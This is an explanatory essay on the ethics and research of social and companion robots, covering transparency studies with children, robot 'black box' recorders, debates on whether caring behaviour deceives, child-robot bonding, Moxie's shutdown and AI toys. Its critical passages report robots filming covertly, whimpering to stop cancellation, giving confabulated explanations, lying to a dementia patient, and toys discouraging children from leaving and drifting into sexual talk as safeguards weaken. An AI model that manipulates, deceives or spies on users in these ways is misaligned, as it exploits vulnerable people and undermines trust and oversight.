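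The researchers had an adult give the explanation partly because a robot that says it lacks self-awareness seems to show some self-awareness. Van Straten's team later had the robot give the explanation itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or didn't mention the subject. This time, the explanation reduced both trust and closeness. Children's tendency to see the robot as human mediated both effects. The explanation may feel more like a rebuff from a playmate than from an adult, but this is only a guess because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

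The 2020 study was less transparent about who controlled the robot. A research assistant secretly operated it, and the children, even those in the group that heard 14 facts about robots, learned only at the debriefing that it didn't work on its own.

### Is lower trust a cost or the aim?

Van Straten and colleagues measured trust as a belief that the robot was honest and meant well. A NAO doesn't mean well or badly, so if children believed that it did, telling them otherwise was meant to lower their trust somewhat. It would be a problem if they also stopped believing a tutoring robot that was right about fractions, or refused to practise with a therapy robot that was helping them. Trust fell only modestly, and the informed children still averaged nearly 4 out of 5.

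The experiments can't answer this question because they measured how much children trusted the robot, but not whether they trusted it at the right times. An informed child who doubted everything the robot said would be like Ruth, whose refusals with her medication robot were no better than random. A better test would use a robot that gave some wrong answers in a quiz. Transparency would have improved informed children's judgment if they rejected more of the wrong answers and still accepted the right ones, but would only have made them warier if they rejected more of both.

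### Explanations that persuade without helping

An explanation can also keep trust from falling. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, Van Den Boogaard and colleagues had 82 people work with a robot on a virtual military mission. The robot pursued the goal they had given it, but not in the way they expected. This reduced their trust when transparency was low, but trust stayed stable when transparency was high.

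That is a good result if the robot had a sound reason to deviate, such as a blocked road. But a persuasive account of a bad decision might protect trust just as well. Suppose a man has a medication robot like Ruth's, and 80 of its 100 recommendations are right (these figures are invented too). Without explanations, he follows 70 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. He refuses the other 10 wrong ones, so he makes 80 correct decisions. With explanations, he follows 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. He refuses the other 2 wrong ones, so he again makes 80 correct decisions. He now follows the robot 96 times instead of 80 and probably says he trusts it more, but he is no more accurate and takes 8 more tablets that he shouldn't.

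If the robot says, "I chose this one because it is right for mornings," the user still has to trust the robot. It would help more to give the user something to check, such as the label and the prescription side by side.

Robots that talk through a large language model make this problem worse. Mazzola and colleagues warn that the model's explanations can contain invented facts or fail to reflect the reasoning that led to the action. The model can generate a plausible explanation for an action it may have had no part in. If a robot's gripper slips and a cup falls, the model might generate the explanation that the robot had judged its user to be finished. She would then hold on to her cup for longer, even though the robot needs a new gripper. Mazzola and colleagues also note that long explanations can interrupt an interaction and overwhelm people, so adding detail is not a remedy.

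### Grading transparency

Engineers can't test a general demand for "transparent" robots, so the standard IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency that an assessor can grade. *IEEE P7001* describes a draft of the standard, which sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A care robot that answered users' questions but kept no records could therefore score well for users and badly for investigators.

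Designers still have to decide how to meet a level. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports an experiment that applied the standard's requirements for non-expert users and bystanders. The robot gave more and better information and supported it with gestures, and researchers put up signs in the room.

A robot's grade indicates how much evidence an accident investigator can expect to find, but she can get that evidence only if something was recording before the accident.

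### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open standard for one. The recorder stores time-stamped data from the robot's sensors, the commands sent to its motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

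Suppose a feeding arm bruises a woman's cheek. If the log shows that the arm kept moving after the software sent a command to stop 2 centimetres from her face, an investigator would examine the motors. If the arm went exactly where the software sent it, the investigator would check the camera image, which might show a reflection that the software had misidentified as a mouth. The recorded decision might show whether the arm was meant to deliver a bite or withdraw. The draft also requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so the investigator would know whom to contact.

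However, almost every field in the draft's running log is optional, including motor positions, camera images and decisions, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than a list of times. The log also has no dedicated field for who was controlling the robot at each moment, which might be the first thing an investigator asked about a robot like NEO. A manufacturer could add such a field.

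It is also unclear how much time the log should cover. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds might be enough to investigate the bruised cheek. But Winfield and colleagues also want to investigate psychological harm, and even 25 hours would reveal little if a companion robot's owner had become more withdrawn over a winter. A longer log would contain more sound and pictures from his home, which he may not want to share. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists the choice of data, the time window and privacy among the questions that still need research.

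Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could also help a robot answer when its user asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. An answer drawn from the log would at least be easier to check than one a language model made up afterwards. But if a language model also wrote the reasons in the log, they could be plausible and still be wrong, so an investigator would need to compare them with the sensor and motor data.

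### People who can't retain what they learn

The children in van Straten and colleagues' study answered questions right after meeting the robot, but a woman with dementia may understand in the morning that her companion robot is a machine and forget by lunch. Telling her once, or having her sign a form, therefore does little to help.

She has to remember less when information is available at the moment she needs it. A light on the robot's head is always visible while an operator is connected, but she has to remember what the colour means. An arm that swings clearly towards the blue cup may work better, because she can understand the movement without learning a code. Someone could also repeat the spoken disclosure every day, though it may upset her if she has forgotten it each time.

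The woman's daughter and the nurse can remember the rest for her. The daughter might insist on being in the room whenever a remote operator takes over, and the nurse can keep track of which jobs the robot does badly. These precautions make the woman safer, but she is no better informed, and she may go on confiding in a robot that she believes is fond of her.

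## Does a robot that acts as if it cares deceive people?

A woman with dementia who confides in a companion robot may believe it is fond of her, and somebody designed the behaviour that gives her this impression. Critics of companion robots call this deception and think it is wrong even if it makes her happy. Some defenders reply that most users know the robot isn't fond of them. Others hold that a robot that consistently acts as if it cares isn't deceiving anyone.

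### The objection step by step

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, was responding to AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which wagged its tail and changed the colour of its eyes to express six "emotions". Advertising described it as a companion with real emotions. Sparrow had no quarrel with AIBO as a toy. He objected to the idea that robots like it could keep lonely old people company. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, extended the argument to care robots in general. It runs roughly as follows:

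1. A robot gives someone the benefits of companionship, as opposed to entertainment, only if she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about her.
2. No existing robot cares about anyone.
3. So these benefits depend on a false belief.
4. People want to be cared for, and not just to believe that they are, so benefits that depend on this false belief don't really make her better off.
5. It is wrong to encourage such a belief on purpose, or to go ahead when one can foresee it, even for the sake of her happiness.
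6. So it is wrong to design robots as companions or to give them to people for that purpose.

To support step 4, Sparrow imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are going to dances and skiing. They would be delighted, but few of us would think we had done right by them. Step 5 rests on Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves. Someone who deceives an old woman to cheer her up is still treating her as an object. Sparrow also thinks users have a weak duty to see the world accurately, but he regards a user who fails in it as foolish rather than unethical, and he mainly blames the designers.

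The virtual reality example supports step 4 less well than it seems. The grandparents lose the rest of their lives to the machine, whereas someone can spend an hour with a robot and then have a visitor. Relief from distress also seems worth something even when it comes from a mistake, and Sparrow and Sparrow accept that, other things being equal, it is better to be happy than sad. A more defensible version of step 4 is that a robot's comfort can't satisfy the wish to be cared for, whatever else it does.

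### Deception that nobody intended

A manufacturer can answer that it never meant anyone to think its robot was alive. Sorell and Draper, two critics of the objection, define deception as intentionally creating false beliefs, so they see none in the use of Paro, the robot seal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that we should look at the person deceived instead of the deceiver. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though no butterfly intended this. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia. The makers designed them as children's toys, but some residents try to feed them and even give up their beds for them.

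Sharkey and Sharkey use "deception" for both a butterfly's markings and a salesman's lie, which is a little odd, but they don't infer that every such deception is wrong. Unlike Sparrow, they judge it by its effects. Relatives might visit less often if a robot seems to care, and people might put a robot that seems to understand in charge of things it can't handle. For example, it might fail to distinguish a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster. Sharkey and Sharkey hold designers and sellers partly responsible for harm that those designers and sellers should have foreseen. For sensitive uses, such as the care of young children, they suggest prohibiting a robot unless its maker can show that it benefits people, much as drug companies must do for their drugs.

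The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects that robots don't return people's feelings. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, quotes her view that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". She fears that children who get company without the demands of friendship may not learn to empathise. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, quotes her as asking "what loving will come to mean". This worry applies even if nobody is fooled. A man could know that his robot feels nothing and still start to find his friends tiresome because they want things from him. Whether this happens often is an empirical question, and Sharkey and Sharkey admit that there is little clear evidence about long-term effects on children.

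### Enjoying the illusion

*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares such machines to stage magic. On this account, the designer and the user create the illusion together, and the user may enjoy it while knowing it is a trick. If so, step 1 of the objection is false, because people can get something from a robot's affection without believing it is real.

There is some evidence that people can become attached to a robot without believing that it cares about them. American soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute, as Danaher recounts in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They presumably didn't think that Boomer had been fond of them. Van Straten's experiments with children gave mixed results, since learning that a robot had no feelings reduced closeness only when the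 robot itself gave the explanation. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno rejects the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental.

Sparrow answers that anyone who loves a robot as she would love a real pet must hold the false belief subconsciously. This makes step 1 very hard to test, since any sign of affection then counts as evidence of a hidden mistake. He is more convincing when he says that people can be fond of a robot in the way they are fond of a car or a watch. That fondness requires no false belief, but people don't get much company from a watch. The soldiers seem to have felt something between this fondness and love for a pet, which his argument doesn't really allow for.

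Sharkey and Sharkey accept that the comparison with magic suits an audience that knows something about robots. They think it works much less well for very young children and for older people with cognitive limitations, who are among the most likely to receive a companion robot. Unlike a magic show, which ends and which people choose to attend, a robot bought by a relative can perform all day in the bedroom of someone who did not choose it.

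### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher thinks that critics have run together several different things. He separates them by what the robot's signal is about:

- **External state deception** is a false signal about the world, such as a medical robot that exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** is a display of a feeling or ability that the robot lacks.
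- **Hidden state deception** conceals something that the robot has or does. His example, borrowed from other writers, is a robot that turns its eyes away while it goes on filming through a hidden camera.

Danaher would judge a robot's false statements about the world by the same rules as a human's. But he argues that a robot's displays of feeling usually aren't deceptive, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. His partner can't look into his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by how he behaves. He denies that facts about biology or brains should override such evidence, since some people have far less brain tissue than usual but behave normally, and we don't doubt their feelings. So if a robot behaves in every relevant way as if it cares, we have the same kind of justification for believing that it does.

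Danaher's claim is about evidence. He doesn't say that feelings are nothing more than behaviour, and he accepts that a robot can mislead us. Painted eyes, for example, might suggest that a robot can see when it can't. But he would find out whether it can see by examining more of its behaviour, such as whether its gaze follows people and whether it can describe what they are wearing.

However, behaviour is good evidence only if we don't have a better explanation for it. A thermometer with 37°C painted on its display is no evidence that a patient is well, however consistent its readings. If a designer wrote "I care about you" into a robot because customers like hearing it, we can explain the sentence without supposing that the robot cares. Danaher could reply that people also learn to say kind things because others like it. But we have further reasons to think that other people have feelings,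 since they are built as we are and grew up as we did. Sparrow and Sparrow add that much of caring makes sense only between beings who have the same frailties, as when a friend's suffering moves us to tears.

### Could a robot be a friend?

Danaher applies the same reasoning to friendship. Aristotle's highest kind of friendship is usually taken to require shared values, honesty, rough equality and time together in varied circumstances. In the essay for IEET, he pointed out that we can't verify a human friend's inner life either: "All we ever have to go on is their performance." He conceded that robots' performances were not yet good enough. He defended the possibility of friendship with robots at greater length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

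He also makes a more modest and more convincing argument. Even if a robot can't be a friend in Aristotle's fullest sense, it can be useful or pleasant, as a tennis partner is, and that has value without any mutual feeling. A robot might also improve a friendship between two people. If it helps a disabled man wash and dress, his friend can visit as a friend instead of as a carer.

Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, argues that friendship is not a performance. People become friends, she argues, by dropping the performance and disclosing true things about their lives. She draws on sociological research on "passing", in which people hide a stigmatised identity to avoid discrimination. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at work may tell one colleague the truth because he wants that colleague as a friend. A robot has never experienced anything, so it has no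 life to disclose.

This may be too strict a requirement for all friendships, since a woman with advanced dementia may have forgotten most of her life and still be a friend. But it answers Danaher's point about performance. A friend who pretends to enjoy our poem might tell us years later what she really thought of it, while a robot could also produce a confession, but only as part of the same performance.

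### What people condemn and what they excuse

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people recruited online to judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each participant read one story.

In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years ago, but the robot says he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot working in a shop helps a colleague, Anita, carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

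| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 23 | 62 | 55% |
| Secret filming | −75 | 78 | 73% |
| Complaint of soreness | −39 | 60 | 55% |

Participants found the lie and the complaint about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint, so people can call something deceptive without condemning it. Most of those who read about Maria offered a justification for the lie, such as preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only 10 called the lie unjustifiable, compared with 38 for the complaint and 58 for the filming. For the complaint, 44 suggested that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Some of those who read about the filming suggested that the robot was guarding against burglars or checking its own cleaning.

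The results don't show how people judge these kinds of deception in general because, as Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, the study used only one story for each. The robot's lie to Maria was kind, while its complaint left another worker to do its share of moving the couch. If it had lied to Maria to sell her something, or told Anita that it enjoyed her company, the ratings might well have been reversed. The story about Maria also ends before she spends the evening waiting for her husband.

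The results don't refute Danaher either, although most participants called the display of soreness deceptive. He says we could judge whether a robot has feelings only from its behaviour, but the story states outright that this robot can't have them, which nobody tells us in real life.

### "I missed you"

Suppose a man comes home after three days away and his robot says, "I missed you." On Sparrow's view, this is false because the robot experienced nothing while he was out. Sharkey and Sharkey cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives because it lacks the mental state. He adds that its makers can foresee this even if they don't intend it. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because a man who knows how the robot works may take the greeting as he takes "welcome" on a doormat, though a six-year-old may take it literally.

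Danaher would ask whether the robot looked for the man or behaved any differently while he was gone. A robot that sat on its charger for three days and greets every visitor with the same words also fails Danaher's test. In that case, he and Sparrow could agree that the sentence is misleading, though for different reasons.

The designer also has an easy alternative. "You've been away for three days" is true, and the robot can say it warmly.

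### The seal that someone believes is alive

A woman with dementia strokes a robot seal, talks to it and thinks it is a real animal. This is deception under Sorell and Draper's definition only if someone meant her to think so. Sharkey and Sharkey say that she is deceived, but that the seal may still be good for her. Sparrow's argument implies that giving her the seal is wrong if her family could foresee her mistake, even if the seal calms her.

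Danaher's account helps least here because he expects people to correct a first impression by observing more of the robot's behaviour. Most people would soon conclude that the seal isn't a real animal because it never eats, but she may be unable to draw that conclusion or remember it.

How the people around a patient present a robot matters. A nurse does not lie by putting a robot seal on a patient's lap and letting her interpret it as she likes, but he does lie if she asks whether it is real and he says yes. He goes further if he tells her that the seal will be sad unless she takes her tablets, because he is using her mistaken belief about the seal to control her.

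Sparrow and Sparrow suggest that it could help to ask a representative group of older people, after giving them time and access to experts, whether they would want robots in such roles. They insist on comparing the robots with realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, because nearly anything looks good compared with no care at all. A family could ask one person a similar question soon after her diagnosis: "If you came to believe that a toy seal was alive, and it comforted you, would you want us to let you keep it?" She may feel differently later, so her answer wouldn't settle everything, but following it would respect her views. How much a robot seal comforts people has to be judged from clinical evidence.

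### The companion that only looks asleep

A companion robot might close its eyes and lower its head but keep recording while its owner undresses or phones her sister about money, then send the recording to its maker. Hardly anyone defends this, and Danaher considers it worse than ordinary spying and calls it betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying and selling, and thick ones, such as friendship and family, which bring duties of loyalty. Betrayal undoes a thick relation, typically for the benefit of a third party. Danaher argues that if a company sells a robot as a friend, the robot must meet a friend's standard of loyalty.

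He finds it ironic that critics who think all such relationships are fake can't easily explain what is special about the harm, since the robot can betray its owner only if their relationship was real. But they can say that the company betrayed its customer by inviting her to relax in front of a device and taking advantage when she did, which is bad enough whether or not the robot was ever her friend. Most of Rosero and colleagues' participants who read about the filming also blamed a person. Of the 161, 111 said that the owner or manager of the property was deceptive too, and only 32 thought that the robot alone was.

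Some recording has a good purpose, such as detecting a fall at night, but the robot doesn't need to look asleep while it records. The maker could keep a light on while the microphone is live, much as NEO's ears are meant to show when a remote operator connects. It could also tell the owner that the robot may still be listening when its eyes are closed.

### Manipulation without deception

Suppose a widower rents a companion robot by the month. He reads in large print in the contract that the robot feels nothing and that the company profits when customers stay, and he believes it. A year later he opens the cancellation page, and the robot lowers its head and whimpers. He knows that a programmer added the whimper to stop people leaving, but he can't bring himself to cancel, and he pays for another year of something he no longer wants.

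The company has treated him badly, even though nobody has deceived him. It encouraged an attachment and then used it against him. The whimper works only by making it painful to leave, and gives him no reason to think the robot is worth the money. Honest labelling doesn't remove the feelings a robot evokes. Torras reports Turkle's point that these feelings are real and strong, even though the robot's own emotion may be simulated.

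Companies can use affection for other commercial ends in the same way. Sharkey and Sharkey describe the roboticist Matthias Scheutz's warning that a company could exploit people's bonds with a robot to sell them its products. Coggins worries that a robot that behaves like a friend can draw out personal facts that people would tell only someone who cared about them, and then send those facts to its manufacturer. A lonely woman might confide in the robot even if she knew this, because nobody else has asked about her day.

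A robot can influence someone's emotions without manipulating them. In one of Torras's examples, a man on a diet sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals, or to remind him how ashamed he will feel later. The robot plays on his feelings, but he chose the purpose and benefits from it. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. Unlike the dieter's robot, which serves its user, the widower's serves the company.

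A false belief and a misused attachment therefore need different remedies. Better information may correct the belief, but the widower already had all the information he needed. Sharkey and Sharkey propose legislation to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, such as into buying things. A company could also turn off its robot's displays of emotion whenever the user is making decisions about money, cancellation or privacy.

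Everyday use is harder to judge. Sparrow and Sparrow note that some robot pets act sulky when their owners neglect them, because a pet that makes no demands soon gets boring. An owner may enjoy this behaviour and may even have bought the robot for it. But if the company finds that sulking adds forty minutes a day to the time people spend with the robot, and adjusts it to add forty more, the owner sees the same behaviour as before, though its purpose is now to increase use.

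## What happens when children form relationships with robots?

An adult whose robot pet sulks can ask who designed it to sulk and why, but a six-year-old probably won't. She may also get her robot from a school, a therapist or a grandparent. Researchers disagree about how such robots affect children. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) cites some who point to benefits for learning, social behaviour and emotional wellbeing, and others who worry about harm.

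### How to measure a child's bond with a robot

Researchers often break a child's relationship with a robot down into closeness, trust and expected support. A child feels close to a robot if she likes being with it and thinks of it as a friend. She trusts it if she believes it is honest and would keep a secret. She expects support if she thinks it would help or comfort her. In *Exploring Child-Robot Interaction in Individual and Group settings in India* (2024), 18 children played a game with a robot alone and 18 played in groups, and then they all answered 13 questions of this kind. The two sets of scores were similar, and the researchers concluded that robots could foster meaningful relationships. That seems premature, because a child may rate any playmate highly right after a good game.

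Rating scales are hard for young children, so some researchers use pictures. In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), children showed how close they felt to the robot by choosing circles that overlapped more or less. Those who had looked after the robot in ways meant to build a connection felt closer to it than those who had done merely useful tasks, but each group had only five children. In *Physical extracurricular activities in educational child-robot interaction* (2016), children drew themselves and then chose a picture to go between the drawing and a photograph of the robot. The researchers also asked about secrets and invitations home, and combined all the answers into one score because a child with no secrets to tell might still want the robot to visit.

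Children's trust also differs with age. *Shall I Trust You?* describes a guessing game in which three-year-olds' trust depended heavily on feelings, especially when their partner was human. Children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs could work out that their partner was no more likely to guess right than they were.

*What Are We Measuring?* (2026) argues that researchers use trust scores as a stand-in for the whole relationship because they have no equally established measure of bonding. It suggests that physical signs, such as lower stress when the robot is present, might work better. Trust scores also don't reliably predict whether people believe what a robot tells them. *Does your robot know?* (2021) describes a pilot in which one child said they distrusted the robot, yet thought that anything it told them "must be true".

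### The robot in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) interviewed 90 children at length for *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. The children were aged 9, 12 and 15, with 30 in each age group. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that the researchers secretly controlled. Robovie showed the child an aquarium, chatted, played I Spy and asked for a hug, and 94% of the children hugged it.

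Then a second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and that the experimenter had hurt its feelings. It said it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter led it in by the arm and ended the session. Another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
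|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Overall, 54% of the children thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. 98% said the same about a person, and none did about a broom. Asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, and one called it "half living, half not".

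The 15-year-olds credited the robot with less than the younger children did, but many still thought it could be a friend. So this way of thinking fades with age more slowly than one might expect, at least with a robot that talks as well as Robovie did.

The answers about rights are harder to interpret. Only 11% said that a person could not sell Robovie, yet 63% thought it would be wrong for aliens who had landed on an Earth without people to sell it. Kahn and colleagues used the alien story to remove human interests from the question, but they also changed the wording from whether a person *can* sell the robot to whether selling it is *all right*. A child who knows that shops sell robots could say that a person can sell Robovie and also that selling it is wrong, without contradicting herself.

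Robovie also told the children it had feelings, and its side of the conversation was guided by a human operator who understood what they said. At the end of the interview, 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was controlling it. The study had no comparison group in which the robot went into the closet without protesting, so it can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of its pleading. Children in van Straten's experiments, described earlier, thought differently about a robot after an adult explained what it lacked.

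The researchers recorded spoken reactions to the closet scene from no more than 4% of the children, although over half later called it wrong. Earlier, Robovie had complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange, and 58% didn't correct it. Many of those children said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. Children who won't correct a robot about their own shoes are unlikely to correct it about fractions, so teachers can't count on pupils to report a tutoring robot's mistakes.

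### Does bonding help children learn?

A single session can't show whether a child's bond with a robot lasts or does the child any good. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) studied 17 children aged 4 to 6 at two Boston-area preschools. Over about two months, the children had eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes with a furry robot called Green, which seemed to act by itself but was controlled by a human operator. Green told stories containing 24 target words and invited the child to tell stories in return.

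On a picture test, the children knew 13.4 of the words on average beforehand and 18.9 afterwards. Since no group went without the robot, some of this gain may have come from elsewhere, including from taking the first test. The 12 children whose later stories matched their level of language gained 6.9 words on average, compared with 2.5 for the others, but that second group started with only five children.

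Nearly all the children (87.5%) said Green was their friend, so the researchers could not use this answer to test whether children who felt friendlier learned more. They instead measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small words, such as "and" or "the", matched the robot's. Adults who get on well tend to match each other in this way. This measure was not significantly related to vocabulary scores.

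Kory-Westlund and Breazeal suggest that rapport might help children learn indirectly, by leading them to copy the robot's phrases. Children with more rapport copied more phrases, and children who copied more phrases scored higher on the final vocabulary test. The first link is reasonably strong, but the second had a p-value of 0.052, above the researchers' threshold of 0.011, which was adjusted for the number of comparisons. The second link also concerns final scores rather than improvement, and a child who arrived with a large vocabulary might well both repeat the robot's phrases and do well on the test.

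An earlier experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Children whose robot had a more expressive voice were more engaged and learned more words. But a lively voice also holds attention, so they may have learned more without being fonder of the robot. To isolate the bond's effect on learning, researchers would have to give two groups the same lessons in the same voice and make only one group's robot friendlier, for example by having it remember the child's news from last week.

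### What robot tutors achieve

In *Social robots for education* (2018), the usual baseline for robot tutoring, Belpaeme and colleagues surveyed 101 studies and concluded that robots had produced results similar to human tutoring on restricted tasks. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal report that the robot was a teacher or tutor in 86% of the studies and a peer or novice in only 9%.

"Restricted" matters because a robot that drills a child on 24 words doesn't have to notice that she is hungry or has misunderstood last month's lesson. Robots don't always add much even to a narrow task. In the food-chain game that Senft and colleagues used to test supervised autonomy, children learned about as much with a robot that gave no help as with one that did. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) finds no evidence that the newest talking toys teach better than traditional toys or time with a parent.

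Children may also work harder with a robot at first because it is new. In an 18-day trial at a Japanese primary school, Kanda and colleagues (2004) put English-speaking Robovies near the classrooms and let pupils approach them freely. Many pupils approached the robots in the first week, but far fewer did in the second. Those who kept coming improved more in English, but they may have already liked English.

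The decline was less clear in the Boston preschools. Overall, children copied the robot less over the weeks, which could mean they were losing interest. But they also used a greater variety of words in their own stories, and Kory-Westlund and Breazeal suggest that they were becoming more inventive. Eight short sessions are too few to show what happens over a full school year, which a school that buys a robot needs to know.

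### What worries teachers

*The case of classroom robots* (Serholt and colleagues, 2017) reports on focus groups with teachers in three European countries. The teachers discussed privacy, the robot's role beside their own, its effects on children (including dependence), and who would be responsible when something went wrong.

Later evidence suggests that robots have added to the work of teachers and other adults more than they have threatened to replace it. Senft's tutoring robot needed an adult to teach it, and the therapy robot in the DREAM project needed one to watch its screen. This could change if robots become reliable enough to leave alone with a class. The teacher would then have to decide when to overrule a robot that her pupils may believe over what they see themselves, as many of the younger children did in Vollmer's conformity experiment.

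There is much less evidence about whether children become dependent on robots. Researchers have shown that children call robots friends, but not that they see less of other children as a result. To find out, researchers would have to follow children with and without a robot for months and record how they spend their time.

The worries about responsibility and privacy have more support, though it comes mainly from products that families bought for their homes.

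### When Moxie's maker closed

Moxie was a $799 companion robot for children. It used a large language model to hold open-ended conversations, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. The manufacturer, Embodied, paid for the remote servers that ran the model. If Embodied stopped paying, a family's robot would stop talking even though nothing in it was broken.

In December 2024, four years after Moxie's release, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out of a critical funding round at the last minute. The company told families in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days. Repairs, customer support and the parents' app would end too. There would be no refunds, although if Embodied sold its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Anyone paying in instalments had to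 contact the lender.

The company promised to delete children's data securely if it dissolved. But if somebody bought the company, the data would go to the new owner, which would decide how to use them under its own privacy policy. Parents reading this couldn't know which would happen.

Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, written as if from the Global Robotics Lab, the fictional laboratory in Moxie's backstory. Keeping up the fiction may have been kind to a five-year-old. It would have suited an older child less well if she wanted to know whether Moxie was frightened. Many of the children in Kahn's study might have wanted to know that. A parent could tell her truthfully that Moxie wouldn't feel anything and that it was all right to miss it.

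The FAQ stated that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally, but Embodied soon released software that did much of this. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* describes a program that families could host at home to run the robot without the company's servers. Families had to install a final update before those servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest, and then set up the program themselves. Embodied referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help.

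OpenMoxie was a generous thing for a failing company to produce, but it helped some families more than others. A child had a good chance of keeping her robot if her mother wrote software, but not if her parents missed the email or couldn't follow the instructions. Embodied also didn't guarantee security or promise further updates, so parents had to weigh their child's attachment against the risk of leaving an unsupported device with a microphone in her bedroom.

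A company that sells a robot as a friend should plan for the robot's shutdown before it sells the first one. It can foresee that children will become attached, because attachment is what it is selling, and start-ups often fail. Embodied's terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice, which protected only the company.

A company can plan for its closure without promising to keep every robot running for ever. It could build in a few games and stories that work offline, and deposit the code for a home server with an outside organisation that would release it if the company closed. It could also set aside enough money to run the servers for, say, three months, so that families had time to prepare. This would make the robot more expensive, and investors may dislike leaving money unused. But a company can't pay for these measures once its money has run out, and in Moxie's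 case families depended on the goodwill of a team that was losing its jobs.

### Talking toys

By late 2025, shops were selling many cheaper toys that worked similarly, some of them simple robots and others soft toys with a chatbot inside. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four of them for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Some talked at length about sex or told the testers where to find matches and knives. When the testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

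The worst of the toys was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singaporean company FoloToy. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that OpenAI, whose model the bear used, suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules on protecting minors. FoloToy later withdrew the bear. Curio, another toymaker, told critics that it designs its safeguards meticulously and encourages parents to monitor conversations through its app. Miko, which makes a small robot called Miko 3, said that facial recognition was optional and that images never left the device.

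In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, published its tests of Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. It judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children. It compared this with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children had AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concluded that the true rate is much higher. But the figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of replies, some of them to questions chosen to see how the toys would cope, and the second is a share of parents. More worryingly, 33% of these parents didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

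PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, began by treating the tester as a child but eventually talked explicitly about sex. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. A parent who tries either toy for five minutes would therefore stop before its safeguards weaken.

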